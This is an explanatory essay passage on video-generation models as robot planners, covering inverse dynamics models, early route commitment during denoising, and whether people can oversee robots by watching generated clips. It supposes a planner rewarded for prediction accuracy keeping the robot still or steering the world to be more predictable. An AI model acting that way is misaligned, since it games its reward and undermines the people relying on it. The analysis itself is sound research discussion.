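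One objection is that the IDM may repair bad frames. An IDM that has only seen real robot poses may well output a possible pose even when the generated arm bends impossibly. This repair makes the motion feasible but does not direct it towards the goal. The results also suggest repair is limited. IRIS's IDM followed frames in which a bowl rose before the fingers had closed, and AoE almost always failed with ordinary generated video.

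An IDM trained on demonstrations could do more, because it may have become partly a policy. If all its training recordings from one kitchen show the robot fetching the mug, researchers could test for this by giving it a video of the robot fetching the sponge there. If the robot still goes for the mug, the plan isn't coming from the video.

Developers usually adapt the image generator using successful robot demonstrations, so the plan may have come from the people who operated the robot. The frames could still contain the plan, but the word "already" in the question would be misleading, because the generator would have learned the plan during robot training.

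DreamGen provides the best evidence, because its generated videos taught a humanoid actions that were missing from the robot recordings used to train its generator and inverse dynamics model. Knowledge of those actions probably came from internet video. But the generator couldn't follow the benchmark's instructions at all before it was trained on robot footage. It seems that a generator can learn what pouring looks like from internet video but needs robot video to learn how a particular arm would do it.

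A cleaner experiment would adapt the generator on goal-free robot recordings too. The generator would then learn what the arm looks like and how it moves, but without any examples of useful tasks. If the robot could still pour water, the knowledge of pouring would have to come from the generator's original training.

The goal comes from the prompt, but the generator has to supply the steps. "Put the cup on the plate" doesn't mention opening the gripper, approaching the cup or lifting it before moving sideways. A person asked to make tea is also given the goal and still has to work out how to do it.

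The more detailed the prompt, the less of the plan the generator has to supply. V-JEPA 2-AC received three pictures of intermediate stages, which gave it part of the plan. A language model does the same when it divides a task into steps and sends them to the generator one at a time. Tests of what the generator contributes should therefore use short instructions and leave out the rewriter.

Finally, some of the competence may come from repeated replanning. A closed-loop robot, which replans from new pictures, might succeed after five bad videos and one good one, so its success rate doesn't show how often the generator produces a usable plan. UniPi and 1X's system avoid this problem because they carry out a whole video without taking new pictures.

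Even with these objections, the goal-free results on simple tabletop tasks are still good evidence that generated frames can contain most of a plan. But the generators behind those results had trained on robots doing tasks.

### When a video model settles on a route

To find out whether a plan exists before the finished video does, researchers can decode what the network predicts partway through denoising. In the notation used earlier, $z_s$ is the partly denoised video and $u_\theta$ is the predicted direction from noise to video. The network's current estimate of the finished video is

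$$\hat z_1 = z_s + (1-s)\,u_\theta(z_s, s, c)$$

Early estimates are blurred, but they often show where things will move.

Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026), in *Video Models Reason Early*, used this method on more than 480 mazes. Most came from Frozen Lake, in which an elf has to reach a gift without entering any of the lakes on the grid. For each square of the grid, software measures how much movement the video contains, which gives a list of numbers $m_n$ after denoising step $n$. The researchers compare this list with the one for the finished video, after step $N$:

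$$C_n = \frac{m_n \cdot m_N}{\|m_n\|\,\|m_N\|}$$

A value of 1 means the movement is distributed over the squares in the same way. On 163 four-by-four mazes, Wan2.2 averaged 0.93 after five of its 40 steps and almost 1 after ten.

Routes on such a small grid often share squares, which raises the score. Newman and colleagues got better evidence from a second test, in which they added noise back to partly finished videos and let the model continue. The new routes differed from the old ones by at most 25% on their measure, compared with 68% for videos that started from different random noise. So the initial noise seems to determine much of the route.

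The early estimates also predict success. Newman and colleagues started many videos, scored each one after a few steps using software given the positions of the elf, gift and lakes, and finished only the two best. With the computation needed for ten full videos, this raised the success rate from 86.8% to 98.7% on the smallest mazes and from 9.9% to 19.7% on the largest.

Early commitment doesn't guarantee a good plan. Wan2.2 reliably solved mazes with routes of up to nine steps, but succeeded less than 10% of the time when the route took 13 steps or more. In some of the failures, the gift jumped to a square beside the elf, or a second elf appeared near the gift. Newman and colleagues describe this as putting the goal ahead of the rules. A simpler explanation is that Wan2.2 was instructed to generate a video in which an elf reaches a gift, and changing the maze is one way to do that when the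 clip is too short to show the whole route. A robot can't follow that kind of plan, because no motor command can produce those changes.

#### Several routes at once

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, found that early estimates often show several possible solutions. In one maze, a robot appears to take both the upper and the lower route before one fades. The researchers inspected 200 examples by hand, mostly using a version of Wan2.2 trained on reasoning problems, and found overlapping or parallel solutions in 72%. They interpret this as the model exploring options and choosing between them.

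A generator would show the same thing without any search. Its best estimate is an average over the videos that are still possible. If $r$ is the route,

$$\mathbb{E}[z_1 \mid z_s, c] = \sum_r P(r \mid z_s, c)\;\mathbb{E}[z_1 \mid r, z_s, c]$$

When two routes are equally likely, this average shows both of them, each half faded. As the noise decreases, the probability of one route approaches 1 and the other disappears. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary uncertainty would look like meaningless blur, whereas the faded solutions they saw made sense. But uncertainty between two sensible videos would also produce faded solutions that make sense. The fact that the likely routes avoid the walls is better evidence of planning, because the network has to use the layout of the maze to avoid them.

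This average may also reconcile the two studies' results. Newman and colleagues' measure could be high while a faint second route was still visible, and the route took more denoising steps to become clear in their larger mazes.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the whole partly denoised video with fresh noise at one step, which cut the model's score on a set of reasoning problems from 0.685 to below 0.3. Replacing a single frame with noise at every step lowered the score much less. They conclude that the reasoning happens across denoising steps and not from frame to frame. The comparison is uneven, though, because replacing every frame erases all the progress so far, while the model can reconstruct a single damaged frame from its neighbours.

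In another, more informative test, they ran the model on two arrangements of objects and swapped the features of one middle layer between the runs during the first denoising step. This swap alone changed which object the model picked out. This is causal evidence that features formed in that step affect the result, at least for the choice of object.

#### Information that the model uses

Finding a route in a network's features doesn't show that the network relies on it. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) makes this point about driving systems. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) similarly cautions that information about future events that can be read from a language model's features may only reflect anticipation, or help with the current word. To show that a network plans, researchers need to change that information and see whether the output changes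 accordingly.

*Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a small version of Wan 2.1 and a video of a bouncing basketball. The ball's path emerged in the first five of 50 denoising steps. The researchers then switched off selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that decide which tokens exchange information. The motion collapsed when they switched off a few heads that showed the path clearly and contributed strongly to the prediction. Switching off other heads that showed the path just as clearly left the motion almost unchanged.

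They also traced some impossible motion to the model fixing positions early. Its attention favours positions close together in the image, so once the ball's position settles in a few frames, the ball tends to stay nearby in neighbouring frames. In one failure, it stopped in mid-air. Weakening this bias raised the model's score for physical plausibility from 29.45% to 39.94% without retraining, and to 41.98% with retraining.

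Li and colleagues use "motion planning" to mean placing an object in each frame. The path of a basketball also forms early in generation, even though the ball isn't trying to reach anything. Early commitment to a path is therefore partly a general feature of generators that draw the broad layout before the details, and by itself it is weak evidence about whether a model can work out how to reach a goal.

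ViDecide's training experiments connect early denoising more closely to decisions. At low noise, the next state of a puzzle is already visible in the training example, so the network only has to clean up the picture. At high noise, it has to infer the next move. Zhang and colleagues therefore changed how much noise they added during training, from $\nu'$ to

$$\nu = \frac{k\,\nu'}{1+(k-1)\,\nu'}$$

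where 0 means a clean video and 1 means pure noise. With $k=10$, an example that would have been half noise becomes about 91% noise. On RoboTwin-Plan, success was 2.6% with no change ($k=1$), 33.3% with Wan2.2's usual setting of 5, and 73.9% with 10. More training at high noise clearly helps the model choose valid moves.

Generators that produce video frame by frame can work differently. In *Causality in Video Diffusers is Separable from Denoising*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) found that the early layers of such models compute nearly the same features at every denoising step, while the deeper layers mainly render the individual frames. They built a model that computes what happens next once per frame and leaves the repeated denoising to a smaller network. Its video quality matched or beat that of strong conventional models.

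Working out the next frame still takes much less foresight than planning a whole task. *Video-Mirai* (2026) trained small decoders to reconstruct later frames from a generator's current features. The reconstructions from an ordinary frame-by-frame generator stayed close to the current frame, while those from a generator trained for foresight were much more accurate. So the usual training doesn't necessarily give a frame-by-frame generator much information about what happens later in the video.

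### Where the goal is kept

Closed-loop robots correct themselves when events differ from the generated video, as the wrist-camera system did after it knocked a block aside. But it isn't obvious which part of such a system pursues the goal.

In VERA, the IDM converts one pair of frames at a time and keeps no record of the task. The generator receives recent frames and the instruction, which the surrounding software supplies again in every cycle. If a person changed the instruction halfway through to ask for the cup to be put back, the generator would produce a video of that instead. The persistence therefore comes from the whole loop, with the goal stored in the instruction.

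The generator still affects how well the robot recovers from errors. It has to detect from the current frames that something has gone wrong and depict a way to fix it. Training only on smooth successes gives it few examples of recovery.

#### Depicting an agent and being one

A predictor can depict an agent without being one. A language model continuing a story about a negotiation can give the buyer and the seller opposing goals and sensible plans for reaching them. The model will continue either character's part, so it would be a mistake to treat one character's goal as the model's own. Similarly, a video generator can depict a careful robot, a clumsy one or a falling ball, depending on its input.

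*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) argues that if a language model works as a predictor, people can get useful results by carefully choosing what its predictions are conditioned on. The most likely continuation may still be harmful. A robot's generator is conditioned on the camera frames and the instruction. If it was trained mostly on examples of people throwing sponges into bins, it will often show the robot throwing one, even when placing it would work better.

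The description fits a generator trained only to match recordings, but it fits less well after training that depends on success. ViDecide's corrective training finds the point where a generated solution failed, then samples other continuations until one succeeds. It then trains the network to turn the noise that led to the bad move into the successful one. At 149 such points in Sokoban, the average probability of choosing the successful move rose from 43.8% to 67.9%. The resulting model still can't respond to anything that happens outside its video unless someone gives it new frames.

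In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work as a tool that shows people plans instead of carrying them out. His example was a map program, which displays a route and leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, replied that this example was too easy, because a more general planner would need a way to decide which plans are good and which of their many consequences to tell the user about.

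A video planner on its own is close to Karnofsky's tool, since its only output is a clip that someone can watch. Adding an IDM and a short control program turns it into a system that acts without human approval. Yudkowsky's concern about choosing between plans applies more directly to search in an action-conditioned simulator, where software ranks many possible futures by a score. A planner that samples one likely video doesn't rank anything, but its user still has to judge the consequences from a few seconds of video.

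### Predictions that the robot makes true

When VERA's generator shows the gripper closing around a cup, the prediction comes true only if the robot acts on it. The robot moves to match the frames, so the prediction helps cause the event it describes. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that makes itself more likely by being made.

The effect is only partial. Predictions about the arm mostly come true because the motors can move it there. Predictions about the cup come true only if contact works as the video shows, and predictions about a person walking past don't depend on the robot at all, unless the person reacts to it. A video is executable when following it leads to roughly the events it depicts. If $F(V)$ is what the cameras record when the robot follows video $V$, this means

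$$F(V) \approx V$$

Accuracy alone doesn't determine which predicted future is best, because many different videos can be accurate. The gripper can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and a video of either path will be accurate if the robot follows it. A video of the robot standing still can also be accurate, as long as nothing else in the scene moves.

*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a 2019 story by Demski, explores this problem through a forecasting system built to be as accurate as possible. The system's predictions change what people do. If it forecasts that share prices will rise, for instance, they rise. A LessWrong post on real-life versions of the story lists a second danger from it, that such a system may push the world towards being easier to predict.

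Ordinary video planners have no incentive to do this, because training compares their output with existing recordings, and changing the world can't improve that score. The incentive could appear if developers rewarded a planner for how closely the robot's later camera images matched its predictions. A planner that kept the robot nearly still would then score well. EVA's generator drifted towards motionless videos for a related reason, since its reward favoured smooth commands.

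Retraining on the robot's own recordings creates another kind of feedback. Suppose the generator shows the gripper passing an obstacle on the left 60% of the time, that this always works, and that passing on the right works half the time. If developers keep only the successes and retrain, the share of videos that go left becomes

$$\frac{0.6 \times 1}{0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5} = 0.75$$

After another round it is about 86%, so in this case the feedback improves the robot. Without the filter, each round would on average preserve the original proportions and any bad habits in the recordings.

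#### Active inference

Active inference, a theory in neuroscience developed mainly by Karl Friston, describes ordinary movement in similar terms. It holds that the brain predicts its sensory input and reduces any mismatch by either revising the prediction or moving the body so that the prediction comes true. To raise an arm, on this account, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes move the arm until the actual sensations match.

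A simplified version of the quantity to reduce is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\| s(a) - g(\mu) \big\|^2$$

where $a$ is the action, $s(a)$ is the resulting sensation, $\mu$ is the brain's estimate of its situation and $g(\mu)$ is the sensation it predicts. If $J$ describes how sensations change with the action, a small step that reduces the mismatch is

$$\delta a = \eta\, J^\top \big( g(\mu) - s(a) \big)$$

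where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. VERA's Jacobian IDM does a similar calculation with the difference between the current image and the predicted one. A low-level controller that pushes a joint until it reaches a commanded position resembles the reflex.

Active inference and VERA handle failed predictions differently. In active inference, the expectation of a raised arm can persist when something blocks the arm, so the mismatch keeps driving the movement. VERA discards its video after four frames and generates another from the new situation. The new video can predict something different, and only the unchanged instruction links one prediction to the next.

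Active inference also uses one quantity to explain perception and movement, and treats a creature's goals as sensations it expects to have. VERA's developers, by contrast, train the generator and the IDM separately, and a person supplies the goal. The theory is a useful comparison for how predicted images can drive movement, but the resemblance isn't evidence that a video generator has goals of its own.

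### Reading the robot's intention from the video

If the frames determine the actions, a person could watch the video before the robot moves and stop the robot if it's about to do the wrong thing. With a separate inverse dynamics model, this works well for large mistakes. A viewer of 1X's generated videos could see that NEO was about to pick up the whole tissue box instead of pulling out a tissue.

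People are much worse at judging whether the motion will work. In the AoE experiments, execution failed for nearly all the Wan2.2 videos that raters had accepted. The gap between acceptance and success was smaller with EVA, where people accepted 83.8% of the videos and the robot succeeded in 52.3% of attempts. By these figures, in at least roughly three in ten attempts, the video showed the robot succeeding but the robot failed.

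Sharper pictures don't solve this problem. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* gives an example in which a sharp, convincing video shows the tip of a robot arm reaching its goal, but relying on the video leads to the wrong action. A viewer can therefore judge from the video which object the robot is heading for much more reliably than whether the robot will succeed.

VERA also decodes only the few frames it is about to execute, so someone who wanted to see further ahead would have to decode the rest separately. Each Rhoda cycle takes a few hundred milliseconds, which is too short for a person to approve each clip. 1X's five-second videos leave more time for a person to check them, but only because the robot doesn't respond to new images while it moves.

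In a joint network, the video may not show what the actions depend on. One policy in the Stanford OpenWAM experiments did very well on LIBERO even though its action tokens had no access to the predicted future. Its video and actions could still agree because both parts had learned from the same demonstrations, but they might disagree on an unfamiliar task.

The problem is clearer in Simple-WAM, because Zhou and colleagues leave its future video as noise. A developer could finish generating the video for a person to watch, but the actions would have come from a forecast that still allowed several futures. The finished video could show the gripper passing to the left of an obstacle while the robot passes to the right.

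Most published evidence on whether robots carry out the predicted motion is visual. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* shows generated frames next to pictures of the robot and reports that the two stay closely aligned. DreamZero's developers similarly found that the robot followed its generated video accurately even when the video was wrong. The failures are especially useful because a robot that repeats the video's mistake is less likely to be relying on a memorised solution.

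A direct measurement would track the gripper in both sets of frames. If $\hat p_i$ is its position in predicted frame $i$ and $p_i$ its position in the matching camera frame, the average error over $K$ frames is

$$D = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \big\| \hat p_i - p_i \big\|$$

A small $D$ would show that the video accurately forecasts the robot's motion. To test whether the video also controls that motion, researchers would have to change the predicted future, for example by moving the gripper's target from the mug to the sponge, and see whether the robot goes to the sponge.
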